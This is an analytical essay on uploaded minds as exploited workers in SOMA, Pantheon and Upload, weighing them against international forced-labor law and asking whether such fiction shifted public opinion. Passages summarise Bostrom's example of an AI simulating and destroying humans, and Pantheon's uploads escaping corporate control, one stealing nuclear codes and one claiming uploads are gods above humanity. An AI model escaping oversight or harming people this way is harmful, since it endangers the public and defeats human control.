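# Uploaded workers and interrogated simulations in SOMA, Pantheon and Upload, and their effect on public opinion

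## Uploaded minds, forced labor and the claim about public opinion

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which a machine scans a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to carry on the brain's work. The resulting mind, called an upload, would remember the person's childhood, recognize their family and, if the scan were good enough, believe it was that person. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but writers have imagined it for decades. The video game *SOMA* (2015) and the series *Upload* (from 2020) and *Pantheon* (2022–2023) all give much of their attention to the fact that somebody else controls the computer an upload runs on.

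Such stories may have changed public feeling by helping people who once saw a program as a tool to picture it as an exploited worker. Judging whether they did requires knowing what the stories showed, who saw them, and what else was going on at the time.

### Uploads and chatbots

An upload is one kind of digital mind, a broad term for any computer-based system that has mental faculties or appears to have them. Chatbots are another candidate. An upload starts from a particular person, whereas the language model behind a chatbot gets its abilities from text by enormous numbers of people and doesn't continue any one person's life.

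That difference affects the argument about consciousness. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that the person could survive the transfer much as a patient survives a coma. They were less sure whether the AI systems of their day were conscious, calling it "not obvious" either way. In early 2024 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, thought it not very likely that language models could have good or bad experiences in any significant way. Someone who believes that consciousness needs living tissue or an immaterial soul may deny that uploads are conscious as well.

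Fiction avoids most of this. The audience of an upload story meets a character with a name and a past, and has little reason to stop believing in that character after the scan. This makes uploads easy to sympathize with, but it also means that a viewer's sympathy for an upload may be a poor guide to what that viewer thinks of a chatbot. A claim about "digital minds" in general has to cover both uploads and chatbots.

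### What an owner could do

A copy is a second running instance of an upload, with the same memories up to the moment of copying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) works out how cheap copying would affect wages. If an upload's work sells for more than the upload costs to run, owners can profit by making more copies, and they go on copying until the price of the work drops to the cost of the hardware and power. Wages sink towards what the paper calls machine subsistence, which may be too little to support a human or an older, less efficient upload. A strike would not help much, since the owner could replace the strikers with copies of whoever stayed at work.

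The same economics encourage owners to delete uploads. An employer who loses a skilled human worker has to find another person whom somebody has raised and trained, while an owner who deletes an upload can immediately start a newer mind on the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom therefore see pressure to erase "obsolete" minds very often. A great many mature minds could then have short lives, though each might have continued for centuries.

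Resetting means stopping an upload and starting it again from an earlier saved state. The upload forgets the day's work, along with the complaint it made, the promise its manager broke and any suspicion that it has done all this before. An owner could also try a threat or a lie and, if it failed, reset the upload and try a better one. Bostrom and Shulman point out that experiments on exact copies could find a mind's psychological weak points, and that an attack perfected on one copy could then be used against all the others. They add that owners might reprogram a digital mind's goals directly.

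Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than a brain, given enough hardware. At a thousand times the speed, an eight-hour night on the office server would be 8,000 hours for the upload, or about four years of full-time work.

Employers have beaten, starved, confined and sold the people who worked for them. An employer of uploaded minds could also run two copies of the same worker or erase his memory of the past week. Because the abuse could happen inside a privately owned machine, where neighbors wouldn't notice it, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need some counterpart to the services that protect children from abuse.

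The strongest term for such treatment is mind crime, which means serious wrong done to conscious beings that exist inside a computation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. *Superintelligence 12* (Katja Grace, 2014) gives an example from the book, in which an AI simulates human beings inside itself to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. The term can also apply to uploads, because the Alignment Forum's definition covers any computation with moral value that someone or something mistreats. But in Bostrom's example the culprit is an AI rather than a company, and the simulated people do no work for anyone, so a story can depict mind crime without being about labor.

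### The three works

*SOMA* is a single-player horror game from Frictional Games, a small Swedish studio. Thomas Grip directed it and Mikael Hedberg wrote it. The studio released it for PlayStation 4 and desktop computers on September 22, 2015, and versions for Xbox One and Nintendo Switch followed in 2017 and 2025. The player controls Simon Jarrett, who wakes in a decaying undersea research station with no idea how he got there. He finds machines there that talk and behave like people.

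*Upload*, a comedy series by Greg Daniels, ran for four seasons on Prime Video from May 2020 to 2025. Amazon's synopsis, as reproduced on the fan encyclopedia Fandom, sets the story in 2033, when six technology firms run virtual-reality hotels for people who upload their minds when they are about to die. Nathan, a young programmer, becomes a guest at one of them after a car crash. The worker in this premise is Nora, a living woman who is short of money and has a customer service job at the hotel.

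*Pantheon* is an animated drama that Craig Silverstein developed from short stories by Ken Liu. It ran for two eight-episode seasons, the first on AMC+ in 2022 and the second on Prime Video in 2023. In it, a bullied teenager starts receiving messages from someone who seems to be her dead father. The series calls an upload an "uploaded intelligence", or UI.

### A yardstick from labor law

Forced labor has a settled definition in international law, set out in a 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It is work or service that someone extracts from a person by threatening a penalty, and for which the person did not volunteer. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), explains these terms. A threat is enough even if no one carries it out, and it may be aimed at the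 worker's family or colleagues. Volunteering means giving free and informed consent to take the job and being free to leave it at any time. A recruiter who gets a yes by making false promises has not obtained that consent.

To count cases, the ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024) reduces the definition of forced labor to two required conditions: the work is involuntary, and coercion keeps the worker from refusing or escaping it. A dreadful job that someone takes freely and can quit is therefore not forced labor, but a comfortable job is if the employer abducted the worker into it. The handbook also warns that nobody can recognize forced labor just by watching people work, because it depends on how they came to the job and what would happen if they left.

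The drafters of the 1930 convention were thinking of living people, so its definition of forced labor applies to uploads only by analogy. The analogy fails when an owner can rewrite what an upload wants, because the definition requires a threat and such an owner has no need to make one. Read literally, the convention does not count an upload as a forced laborer if its owner has edited it to be enthusiastic about the work. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid putting an AI to work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving any, but they concede that consent is not a reliable safeguard, because makers can engineer it and because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

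A yardstick for the plots therefore needs the questions that a labor inspector would put to any workplace, and two more about the mind itself:

1. Consent: did the person agree to this work, knowing what it was? Copies make this harder. A copy remembers signing a contract that only its original signed, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one.
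2. Pay: does the upload receive anything it can use? Unpaid work is not forced labor in itself, or every volunteer would be a victim, but ILO and IOE count the withholding of wages among the means of coercion. An upload's wage might be nothing more than running time, in which case dismissal is death.
3. Freedom to leave: can the upload quit, and does it have anywhere else to run? An upload whose only way out is deletion is not free to go.
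4. Ownership of the mind: does somebody hold the upload as property, to sell, license or duplicate? This question comes from the Slavery Convention of 1926, which defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership.
5. Control of its memory: can somebody else erase, restore or alter what the upload remembers? The nearest thing in labor law is deception, and the likeness is weak, because a deceived worker may eventually find out.

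These five factors are not equally important. Consent and freedom to leave are part of the definition of forced labor, while missing pay is closer to a symptom. An upload can be owned and have its memory controlled without doing any work, as with a paying guest or with a prisoner under interrogation, the situation in *SOMA*'s best-known scene. The first question is therefore whether the upload is working.

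### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that *SOMA*, *Pantheon*, *Upload* and similar fiction led the public to see digital minds as possible victims of labor abuse. It holds only if people saw or played the works, the works presented uploads as wronged workers, and the works changed their audiences' attitudes.

A claim about public opinion implies a large audience. A work with a small following might still matter if critics or campaigners spread its ideas to people who never saw it, but someone would have to show that they did. The content of the works needs an equally strict reading, because a viewer can pity an upload for being dead, lonely or lied to without ever thinking of it as an employee. Such pity is not evidence for a claim about labor.

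Causation is the hardest part of the claim to establish. People choose what they watch, and someone who already worries about the treatment of machines is probably more likely to watch two seasons of *Pantheon*. If a study found that its fans care more about uploads, their concern could just as well have led them to the show as come from it. The timing also makes the show's effect hard to isolate. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said he believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and *Pantheon* and ChatGPT were both released later that year. Conversations with chatbots are therefore an obvious alternative explanation for any later rise in concern for digital minds.

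A little evidence predates the chatbots. Three years after *SOMA*, Bostrom's *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018) still placed the subject outside the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise in mainstream debate without seeming eccentric. An undated entry on mind crime at LessWrong, a discussion forum, includes the complaint that "literally nobody" outside two research institutes ever talked about it. Both remarks are evidence against a quick effect of the game on public debate, but they are much weaker evidence about what its players felt, and Bostrom wrote before either series existed.

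If the claim is wrong, there are three main possibilities. The first is that the works reflected existing attitudes. Audiences knew about slavery, bad bosses and overbearing technology companies long before 2015, and a writer who wants them to feel for an upload can draw on all of it. In that case, people who have never seen or played these works should be just as concerned about uploads once someone describes the situation to them.

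The works may instead have changed attitudes without raising concern for exploited uploads. A digital afterlife with hotel service might make viewers like the technology and want it for themselves. If uploads can be copied and do a job for the price of electricity, viewers may sympathize more with living workers and see uploads as their competition. A survey that measured only whether respondents had become "more concerned about uploading" would not distinguish fear for human workers from concern for the uploads.

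The remaining possibility is that the works had no measurable effect. They may still have had some effect, since a small study can easily miss a small change, and a change that fades within a week will not show up in a survey a year later. The possibilities can also overlap. A series can draw on an existing dislike of technology companies and also strengthen it. The claim about public opinion would still hold in that case, provided the series did strengthen the dislike and the effect extended to opinions about uploads as workers.

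## SOMA: waking a copied man to get a security code

Most of *SOMA* takes place in 2104 on Pathos-II, a seabed station, a year after a comet burned the surface of the Earth. Nearly everyone on the station has died since. The player's character, Simon Jarrett, is an upload made from a brain scan the original Simon had in 2015, though he doesn't learn this at first. His companion, Catherine Chun, is also an upload. She was an engineer on the station until a colleague killed her. She now runs on a handheld device, the Omnitool, which Simon has to plug into a terminal before she can talk to him.

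Before her death, Catherine built the ARK, a computer on which scans of the crew can live in a simulated paradise. She and Simon want to launch it into space. But the ARK is in the Abyss, where the water pressure would crush Simon's diving suit, so they plan to go down in a submarine called the Dunbat. The Dunbat is at a site called Theta, behind a door that needs a security code, and nobody left there can tell them the code.

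### How they get the cipher

They choose Brandon Wan, who worked for the station's security officer and knew the cipher, according to The Escapist's *Theta Cipher Puzzle Solution Guide*. The Reddit user elaine_benes (2015) writes in *Timeline of events in SOMA* that he was a "wrangler" who arrived from another site in August 2103. Catherine scanned him for the ARK later that month. He died the following January after luring the station's monsters towards himself so that others could escape.

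Gamepressure's walkthrough *Theta station* gives the order of events. The player gets the laboratory's computers running by restarting a router in a dark room patrolled by a blind monster. A storeroom next to the laboratory holds racks of memory chips, nearly all ruined. The player finds a good one, plugs it in, picks "WAN, Brandon" from a list of scans and presses a button marked "Upload". A new screen offers a choice of surroundings, such as a beach or a ski lodge, and a button marked "Run". When the player presses it, Wan wakes up in the chosen place and Catherine tries to get him to tell her the cipher.

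The last thing Wan remembers is a scan at Theta, and a moment later he is on a beach. He panics, and the run ends without the cipher. Coconote's *Exploring Consciousness in Soma Game*, the transcript of a video essay, says he panics because he can't bear even a hint that he might not have a human body. Some players think he may instead suspect that the WAU, the station's AI, has trapped him to get his secrets. That would be a sensible suspicion, because the WAU has been taking over machines and bodies, although it is someone else who has trapped him for his secrets.

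Each new run starts from the scan of August 2103, so Wan has forgotten the beach and everything he suspected there. Simon and Catherine remember what alarmed him and can keep trying until one run fools him.

The player succeeds by deceiving Wan about both where he is and who is with him. From a computer beside the scanning chair, the player copies a setting called "Scan Room" onto a second chip, so that Wan will wake up in the room he remembers being in. The player also searches Wan's cabin and plays a recording of his girlfriend Alice's voice, which lets Catherine impersonate her and adds "Alice" as an option on the simulation screen. In the simulated scan room, with Alice apparently beside him, Wan stays calm and gives up the cipher.

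Catherine then tells him that he is in a simulation, and the run ends for good. The player can delete the stored scans, shut down the computer, or both. The cipher turns out to be of little use for what they wanted. According to Fandom, the WAU has already taken over the Dunbat and put a copy of somebody's mind into it, so Simon and Catherine have to find another way down.

### Why torture is the wrong word

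Two people wake a man again and again, frightening him each time, until he gives up a security code. Someone could understandably call this torture. The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering, inflicted intentionally for purposes such as getting information. The definition also requires the involvement of a public official, but that hardly matters in the game's world because no governments are left.

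Simon and Catherine do want information from Wan, but neither walkthrough mentions any control for hurting him. The player chooses a place and a companion, and every failed run fails because Wan is distressed. A torturer increases the victim's suffering until he talks, but Wan talks only when Catherine keeps him calm. His terror is a by-product of failed attempts to deceive him.

They are still at fault. After the first run they know that a strange beach distresses him, so if they try the ski lodge next, they risk distressing him again. Treating him this recklessly is a serious wrong, though a different one from torture.

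The evidence for deliberate cruelty is how Catherine treats Wan at the end, when she has the cipher and needs nothing more from him. An entry on the fan wiki TV Tropes says that she "weirdly gloats" and that Wan's last moments are full of horror. Another entry on the same page suggests that she may just have been under stress and not thought of the copies as human. Players who discussed the scene in 2016 remembered her apologizing. One still thought it cruel to tell a man on his deathbed that the whole thing was a trick, and another guessed that she was relieving her own conscience.

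If Catherine was gloating, she is guilty of malice, although even then she isn't using Wan's pain to get anything. An apology would suggest that she thinks the Wan in front of her can be wronged, even though he has only seconds left, because people don't normally apologize to a file.

### Is Wan wronged?

The best-known defense of what Simon and Catherine do may be Shamus Young's *SOMA EP10* (2016), a post accompanying a video series of him and his friends playing the game. Young found the ethics of the scene tricky but had shrugged it off at the time. He thought Simon and Catherine were "slightly upsetting someone for twenty seconds for our own survival", and that Wan wouldn't remember it. He wrote that he might have felt differently if they had been causing physical pain. He also thought that Wan should have coped better, having grown up around this technology.

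That last complaint is unfair to Wan, as Young partly admits. One commenter pointed out that the station's scanning equipment was first used to let people control robots, and that Catherine's idea of storing the crew in a simulated world was new. Another observed that people still panic on their first flight, more than a century after the airplane was invented.

Other commenters disputed Young's description of what happens. One, who posts as Daemian Lucifer, said that anyone who pulled off a headset and found the whole world changed would be much more than slightly upset. He also objected to talk of resetting Wan's memory. In his view, they kill a man, create another copy of him, and kill that copy a minute later.

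There are two separate accusations here, that Wan suffers and that somebody kills him, and they depend on different assumptions about copies.

The accusation about suffering requires only that the running scan can feel fear. It applies whether the man on the beach and the man in the ski lodge are one person terrified twice or two people terrified once each. Young treats Wan as a person who is upset, rather than arguing that a program feels nothing, and relies on the upset being short and soon forgotten.

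Forgetting does help Wan. If he remembered every run, he would be in a far worse state by the fifth and would have to live with the memories afterwards. But if a hospital operated on a patient who was awake and terrified, then gave her a drug that erased her memory of it, she would still have been terrified, even though she was spared the nightmares, and the hospital should have prevented that if it could. Young also doesn't mention that forgetting makes it easier to put Wan through another run, because Wan can't complain about the last one or be on his guard in the next.

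Whether a restart kills Wan depends on what a person is. Young says that when he talks about dying he cares about the "continuity and fidelity" of someone's thoughts, and much less about which cells or machine they run on. But the Wan who wakes in the ski lodge doesn't continue the thoughts of the Wan who panicked on the beach, because both continue from the scan. Although Wan's mind is back within moments, Young can say that nobody has died only if he takes the looser view that a man survives as long as some earlier version of him can still be started. On that view, Wan loses only his memory of the time since the save.

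Daemian Lucifer's position depends on the opposite view, that each run becomes a separate person as soon as it starts, with its own interest in continuing to exist. On this view, the stored scan is no comfort to the man on the beach, because whoever wakes from it will be someone else.

The two views also lead to different judgments about the choice at the end of the scene. If Wan survives through his scan, the restarts are minor and deleting the scan is grave, at least if no other copy exists. If each run is a separate man, the restarts kill people and deleting an idle file does not. A commenter called Entropy applied the second view to Simon's scan, which is also on the computer. He wrote that the scan wasn't sentient, but that the WAU could use it to wake more Simons in robots, so he deleted it to spare them.

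Survival is another possible defense of the lie. People generally accept that someone escaping from a burning building may lie to a stranger to get a door open, and a lie about Alice is not obviously worse. Wan also has reasons to help, since he died so that others could get away and the ARK is meant to carry people like him. These reasons make the deception less of an attack on his interests, but they also make it a pity that nobody can simply ask him for the cipher. Neither walkthrough lists an option to explain everything and ask, and the explanation would probably terrify him.

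If scans can feel while they run, Young has given good reasons to think that the wrong is small and that the emergency may justify it, but he hasn't shown that there is no wrong. His argument is also stronger for a single run in the most convincing setting available than for a series of careless attempts.

### The player's part in it

In *SOMA* the player chooses the beach and presses "Run", whereas a film's viewer would watch somebody else do this to Wan. Joshua Calixto (2024), in *It's Always Heads*, argues that taking part changes how the game's scenes feel, because a player can't look on with a spectator's detachment. Calixto is writing about a different scene, but the point applies at least as well to Wan's.

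The player has little freedom, however, because the story stops at a locked door until Wan gives up the cipher. We usually blame people less for what they couldn't avoid, so a player who takes the only action that advances the story seems to have a decent excuse.

The first problem with this excuse is that the player can always stop playing. According to Video Highlight's *SOMA*, a machine-made summary of a talk by the game's director, Thomas Grip, some players who asked for refunds wrote that they were distressed at having to harm a friendly robot. The summary is weak evidence and concerns a different scene, but it suggests that a few people did refuse to go on.

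The other difficulty comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that having no alternative doesn't excuse a person who would have done the same thing anyway. By that argument, a player who happily wakes Wan for the fifth time isn't excused by the fact that the door would otherwise have stayed locked. The argument doesn't apply to a reluctant player who does it only to open the door. In The Astronauts' *SOMA and the Lost Layer of Narrative Design* (2015), a game designer who had worked out a storytelling method with Grip explains their rule that players should understand and agree with their goals. He says that in *SOMA* he sometimes disagreed and went along mechanically, just to progress. He doesn't say this happened with Wan, and he seems to have loved that part, since he calls "the scan puzzle" one of the best in the history of video games.

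Complicity also requires a victim, and nobody is hurt when a player presses "Run", because the game's Wan is a script and an actor's recorded voice. Surveys find that people have very little moral concern for video game characters, and in this case they seem to be right. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* nevertheless argues that simulating a killing is disrespectful, and therefore wrong unless something outweighs it, even when the target is a zombie or the killing would be justified in real life. By this argument, if ending a run counts as killing Wan, Simon's emergency would not fully excuse the player. A Substack essay, *SOMA: They're (Not) Us*, goes much further, claiming that players harm the characters just by starting the game, since otherwise the comet would never have hit. Taken literally, this would make every player of any sad game guilty, whatever they did in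 it.

A more useful test is what the player does that the plot doesn't require. Someone who follows The Escapist's list of steps gathers both chips and Alice's voice without a failed run, and apparently needs to wake Wan only once. Much of the repetition therefore comes from players experimenting, which is how people normally solve puzzles. A player who works out the solution and then runs the beach simulation again to hear what Wan says is doing something Simon had no need to do. Deleting the scans is also optional. The studio wanted a difficult choice in each of its major puzzles, according to PlayStation Blog's *Soma Brings Chilling Sci-fi to PS4 Today*, but in this one the clearest choice comes after the interrogation.

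Pressing the button may make players feel sorrier for Wan, or less sorry. The day after the game's release, Grey Dragon (2015), in *Stuck in Theta labs*, told other players on the Steam forum that Wan panicked every time and that they were stuck. They soon added the solution, which was to load background data that made the simulation "more convincing". They wrote about Wan as an obstacle to get past. One possible explanation, from one of Young's commenters, is that dealing with panicking people can shut down a helper's emotions and make the helper concentrate on solving the problem. These two comments don't show what most players felt, but they are a reason not to assume that the scene moved everyone who finished it.

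### The other scans

Simon's own scan has the longest history, and his consent covers each new use less clearly. In 2015 he had brain damage from a car crash and, according to Ed Smith in *Ideologies Kinda Feller*, volunteered for an experimental scan because he didn't want to die. The researchers planned to test cures on a computer model of his brain. *SOMA and I* (2018), a Blog of the APA post by a student of philosophy of mind, remarks that Simon doesn't seem to have thought about the copy. If the model was accurate enough to stand in for him, each failed treatment may have been tested on another conscious Simon.

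Simon was scanned on May 2, 2015, according to elaine_benes's chronology, and died on June 1. Shortly before his death he let the researcher, David Munshi, keep the scan for future work, so that some part of him could live on. In 2104 the WAU ran the scan and put the result into a dead woman's body. One could argue that "living on" covers this, though nobody had it in mind at the time. But the Simon who wakes up can't remember giving this permission, because his memories stop on May 2, and he learns of it only secondhand.

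Carl Semken seems not to have agreed to be scanned. The WAU probably scanned him while he was in a pilot seat, a chair for controlling robots remotely, and he went on to do a repair without knowing it had happened. The player later meets a copy of him in a broken machine and has to get past it. According to TV Tropes, the player can either cut the power, which kills the copy, or throw a nearby switch that leaves him screaming. His screaming is closer than anything in the Wan scene to the physical pain that Young said might have changed his mind.

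Simon also becomes a copy of a copy. He needs a stronger suit to survive in the Abyss, and Catherine offers to move him into one. He wakes up in the new suit and hears his own voice from across the room, because the Simon in the old suit is still there. The player can shut the old Simon down or leave him to wake up alone. Calixto notes that the decision has no effect on the rest of the game. Simon is copied again at the end, when one Simon wakes up on the ARK and another is left on the seabed.

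### How far any of this is labor

The first test for forced labor is whether the upload is working, and it is hard to say that Wan is. He tells his girlfriend a code. He doesn't know that anyone wants a service from him, and nobody threatens him with a penalty. One of Young's commenters proposed a method that would have been closer to forced labor, in which two Wans run at once and are told that whichever gives up the code first can go on existing.

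On some of the other questions, Wan is as badly off as any upload could be. He agreed to be scanned so that he could live on the ARK, but never agreed to be interrogated. He can't leave the simulation. Whoever is at the terminal can load, copy or delete him as if he were property, and can erase his memory by pressing a button. The question of pay doesn't apply to him. He resembles a prisoner whom the police trick into talking, or the victim of a confidence trick. A player could finish the scene convinced that people can do terrible things to a copied mind, and still not have thought about employers.

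Some of the station's robots look more like laborers. The video essay on Coconote describes copied minds that have been "lobotomized" so that they don't reflect on themselves, and that keep doing meaningless work at the bottom of the ocean. That would be an awful thing to do to a person. But the WAU isn't much like an exploitative employer, because it is trying, in a deranged way, to keep humanity alive, and it doesn't sell the robots' work or use them to save on wages.

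Simon may be the upload in *SOMA* who comes nearest to being an exploited worker. He does nearly all of the physical work of getting the ARK into space, at great risk, and expects a place on board in return. According to TV Tropes, Catherine leads him to think he will be transferred there. But according to the essay on Coconote, she tells him the truth about copying and just doesn't press it when he misunderstands. If TV Tropes is right, she won his agreement with a false promise, so by the yardstick he hasn't really consented. She doesn't coerce him, though. She has no means of punishing him, and he keeps going because the station is falling apart and he has nowhere else to live.

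## Pantheon: engineers uploaded and made to work

Unlike Simon Jarrett, the main uploads in *Pantheon* have employers. David Kim was a programmer at Logorhythms, an American technology company, and Vinod Chanda was an engineer at Alliance Telecom, a rival in Mumbai. Each company destroys its employee's brain by scanning it, then keeps him working as an uploaded intelligence (UI) who does not know what has happened to him.

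### David Kim's second job at Logorhythms

David agrees to the scan after his doctors give him four weeks to live. The scan uses a laser to peel his brain away and cannot be reversed. His wife, Ellen, opposes it because she thinks it would be suicide, while David sees it as a way to live forever (Lock, 2022, *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 2 Recap*).

Logorhythms told Ellen that David's upload had failed, but it had worked, and the company was using him to solve complex equations, according to In Asian Spaces' blog review, *Emotion is important for creative problem solving* (2022). Peter Waxman, the head of research and an old family friend, later admitted to Ellen that the company had partitioned David's mind, keeping parts of it out of use. Progress stalled until the researchers restored his emotions. He became much more productive, but his memories also returned, and he started sending his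 daughter, Maddie, messages made of emojis.

Allie Demetrick's student essay *Pantheon: Authenticity, Perception, and Embodiment* calls David "a digital slave" who doesn't know that he has died. That seems fair for the time before his memories came back. Demetrick also writes that the company converted him without his consent, which is an overstatement, because he agreed to the scan. But he agreed to it as a route to immortality, and there is no sign that he agreed to do equations for years with half his mind missing.

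Logorhythms restored David's emotions because he solves problems better when he cares about something. *In Asian Spaces* adds that both David and Chanda got hints of their former lives to keep them motivated, and that David's motive was a better future for his family. The company therefore can't easily excuse itself by saying that it was only running a program, since it exploits his love for his family to make him work.

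When Ellen and Maddie confront Julius Pope, the chief executive of Logorhythms, at the company, he refuses to hand over David's data on the grounds that David's mind is the company's intellectual property. Ellen threatens him with a power of attorney. The threat is odd because a power of attorney normally ends when the person who gave it dies, and Ellen doesn't believe David is alive. She thinks the upload is a simulation and wants the company to delete it.

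Maddie ends the argument by pressing a button on a bracelet, which lets in Laurie Lowell. Laurie was the first person Logorhythms successfully uploaded, and she has already escaped. She takes down the company's systems, costing it millions of dollars a second, and Pope gives up the files. David phones home that evening.

Even after Maddie rescues her father, David, his files still contain the virtual cage that Logorhythms built for him, and he can't get out of it until Laurie teaches him how two episodes later. The company then finds and destroys the servers he is running on, and his family has to set up new ones in a basement. Logorhythms has also kept a copy of him. In the second season, it lets a teenage prodigy, Caspian Keyes, test a repair on this other David, and deletes him as soon as the test succeeds.

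### Vinod Chanda's working day

Chanda first appears as an enthusiast for uploading. Over breakfast in Toronto, he tells executives from a rival company that whoever makes the right bets on the technology will control the future. Berman (2022), in *The Year’s Wildest TV Tech Thriller Is a Cartoon*, mentions his excitement about freeing people from white-collar drudgery. In *Character Biography*, rogue_wildcard, the fan who runs Sanctuary, a website about Chanda, writes that he wants UIs to become the new workforce while humanity retires and enjoys the proceeds, though he doesn't say what the UIs would get out of it.

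Kidnappers working for his boss, Ajit Prasad, lure him into the wrong car on his way to the airport. He wakes in an operating room, where Prasad calls him a traitor for dealing with a competitor. Lasers then take his brain apart while he is still conscious.

Chanda finds himself at work in what looks like an ordinary office, with no memory of the kidnapping or the surgery. According to *Reign of Winter*, The Review Geek's recap of the third episode, he writes 80 pages in 12 seconds, which last 12 days for him. At that speed, an eight-hour night for Prasad would last Chanda almost 79 years. But Chanda experiences writing fewer than seven pages a day, a normal pace for a diligent employee. Prasad can therefore get an enormous amount of work out of him without giving him any reason to feel overworked.

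Then the loop restarts and Chanda forgets it all. During the loop, a call from his mother makes him work harder because he wants to provide for her. The Sanctuary biography describes his job as writing technology patents and dreaming up the future. He had much the same interests when he was alive, so the work itself gives him no clue that anything is wrong.

He learns the truth from Prasad's earlier victims, people from the slums of Mumbai whom Alliance had uploaded. They come through the walls of his office, take hold of him and turn him towards a monitor playing a recording of his own brain surgery. They also teach him what a UI can do, and he escapes without alerting Prasad. *In Asian Spaces* guesses that he left a version of himself behind to do the busywork. If so, Chanda's escape was incomplete in the same way as David's, because a version of him is still working at that desk.

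In the same episode, David plays an online game with his daughter. The reviewer John Edward Betancourt wrote that a digital afterlife could be heaven or hell depending on who keeps the server running.

### Is it forced labor?

Both men are certainly working, which was in doubt for Brandon Wan in *SOMA*. Chanda's case is easier to judge, because his employer abducted him, killed him and shut him in a place he can't leave. Consent has to be informed, and Chanda doesn't know that he is dead. If someone asked him during the loop, he would probably say he was there by choice, because he took a job at Alliance years ago and thinks he is still doing it.

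Chanda's case doesn't fit the 1930 convention neatly, because the convention requires a threat and nobody threatens him while he is in the loop. The deception makes threats unnecessary. The ILO's test for counting cases fits him better because it requires coercion rather than a threat, and locking a kidnapped man in a simulation is coercion whether or not he knows he is confined.

Logorhythms has a better defense than Alliance because David was an employee who signed up for the company's own experiment and could have guessed that it wanted a working upload. His consent might justify the first day of work, but not the years afterwards, because a worker must be able to withdraw consent and Logorhythms had blocked the memories he needed to do that. Laurie's case is worse than David's at the start because she was in a coma after a car crash when the company scanned her, so she couldn't consent.

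The people from the slums are harder to classify. *In Asian Spaces* describes them as volunteers who gave up their lives because Alliance promised to support their families forever. That support would be a kind of wage, though the workers never see it, whereas David and Chanda don't seem to be paid at all. If Prasad was lying about the money, the volunteers' consent is worthless. If he kept his word, Alliance still took advantage of people so poor that dying looked like a reasonable way to provide for their children, but that isn't quite the same wrong as kidnapping an engineer.

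There is little room for dispute about ownership and control of memory in Pantheon. Pope tells David's widow that David is property, and both companies decide what their uploads remember.

Neither man could have quit by himself, and in both plots other uploads get them out. Laurie has more leverage than the strikers Shulman and Bostrom expected to fail, because she is already outside and can shut down the rest of the business.

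### The flaw

Every uploaded intelligence (UI) in the first season is dying because a defect in the technology erodes its mind. The more processing power a UI uses, the faster this happens. Laurie, the longest-running of the Logorhythms uploads, has begun to glitch. Chanda's friends from the slums, whom he calls the Clan, are in the late stages, and he holds a funeral for one of them before he understands the cause of death.

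Logorhythms knows about the flaw. It has raised Caspian, a clone of its late founder Stephen Holstrom, in a staged household with two company agents posing as his parents, so that he'll grow up to be the genius who can fix the flaw. Meanwhile, the company keeps using flawed uploads.

Without a defect like this, an upload wouldn't get tired or ill, and its owner could claim that running it at full speed around the clock did no harm. The flaw makes overwork physically dangerous again. David is like a stonecutter breathing dust in a workshop whose owner has read the medical reports. An upload's owner may have even less reason to slow down, because he can start a fresh worker from a saved copy. Near the end, Laurie asks her husband Cody not to restore her from the code that Logorhythms holds in Norway.

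When governments start making their own UIs, they hide the flaw from them. One is Joey Coupet, a former astronaut whom the Pentagon has uploaded. Her husband learns about the flaw from Maddie and Caspian and pulls a gun on Caspian to make him hand over the cure. Even those who chose to be uploaded didn't know that the work would kill them, so their consent wasn't properly informed.

The flaw also gives employers a new hold over workers who have escaped, because a worker who will die without a treatment that only his boss can supply isn't really free to resign. In the second season, Holstrom becomes a UI himself. He kills Zhong Shuchun, a UI from China, and uses her code to make an upgrade that slows the decay in Chanda and in another Chinese UI, Han Ping. The two then recruit other UIs for him, though they come to doubt him.

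All this makes the labor plot grimmer, but it may also draw attention away from the employers. The flaw would kill even a UI who worked for nobody, and David uses up the last of his strength on something he freely chose. A viewer could easily start to see the UIs as patients who need a cure and stop asking who put them to work.

### Laurie Lowell and Chanda on what uploads are

Laurie and Chanda have both been prisoners of a company, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether a UI is still human. PopMatters' *Pantheon's House of High-Tech Mirrors* quotes Laurie's line "We are you", which is also the title of the seventh episode. She thinks a UI is still a human being, in a more evolved state. Chanda speaks of "our kind", which he thinks is no longer human. According to Sanctuary's *Character Biography*, he tells Laurie and David that UIs are now above humanity, like gods, and that he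 has built a world where he can lead the new ones.

Much in the plot supports Laurie's view. The UIs remember their lives and still love the same people. Laurie goes back to working with her husband, and David tells Ellen that his love for her and Maddie is what he is. Chanda himself fears for his mother's safety and tells her to leave Mumbai, which an indifferent god would be unlikely to do.

Chanda can reply that he has lost his body and lives at a speed no human can follow, and that humans have shown him what they do with a mind they can own. Losing his body matters a great deal to him because he had trouble controlling his temper from childhood and took up boxing to deal with it. Now that he can't box, he describes his rage as an "infinite scream, at maximum volume." This is evidence for both sides. The rage is the old Chanda's, so he is in that sense the same man, but uploading took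 away his only way of living with it.

Laurie wants to tell the world that UIs exist, but Chanda is sure that the public would exterminate them. He turns out to be partly right. After the news gets out, the American government commissions Safe Surf, a program that hunts down and kills UIs. But by then people have seen a UI, Chanda himself, steal nuclear codes. Twenty years later, many people are choosing to upload, and governments have set up regulated data centers to protect them, which is closer to what Laurie hoped for.

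If Laurie is right, Logorhythms has held a woman captive and used her mind, which people can condemn without a new moral theory. Chanda's view doesn't imply that enslaving UIs is acceptable, since a separate kind of being can also deserve decent treatment, as animals do. But sympathy is harder on his view, because the audience would have to care about the working conditions of someone who says he is their superior and no longer one of them.

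### From victim to threat

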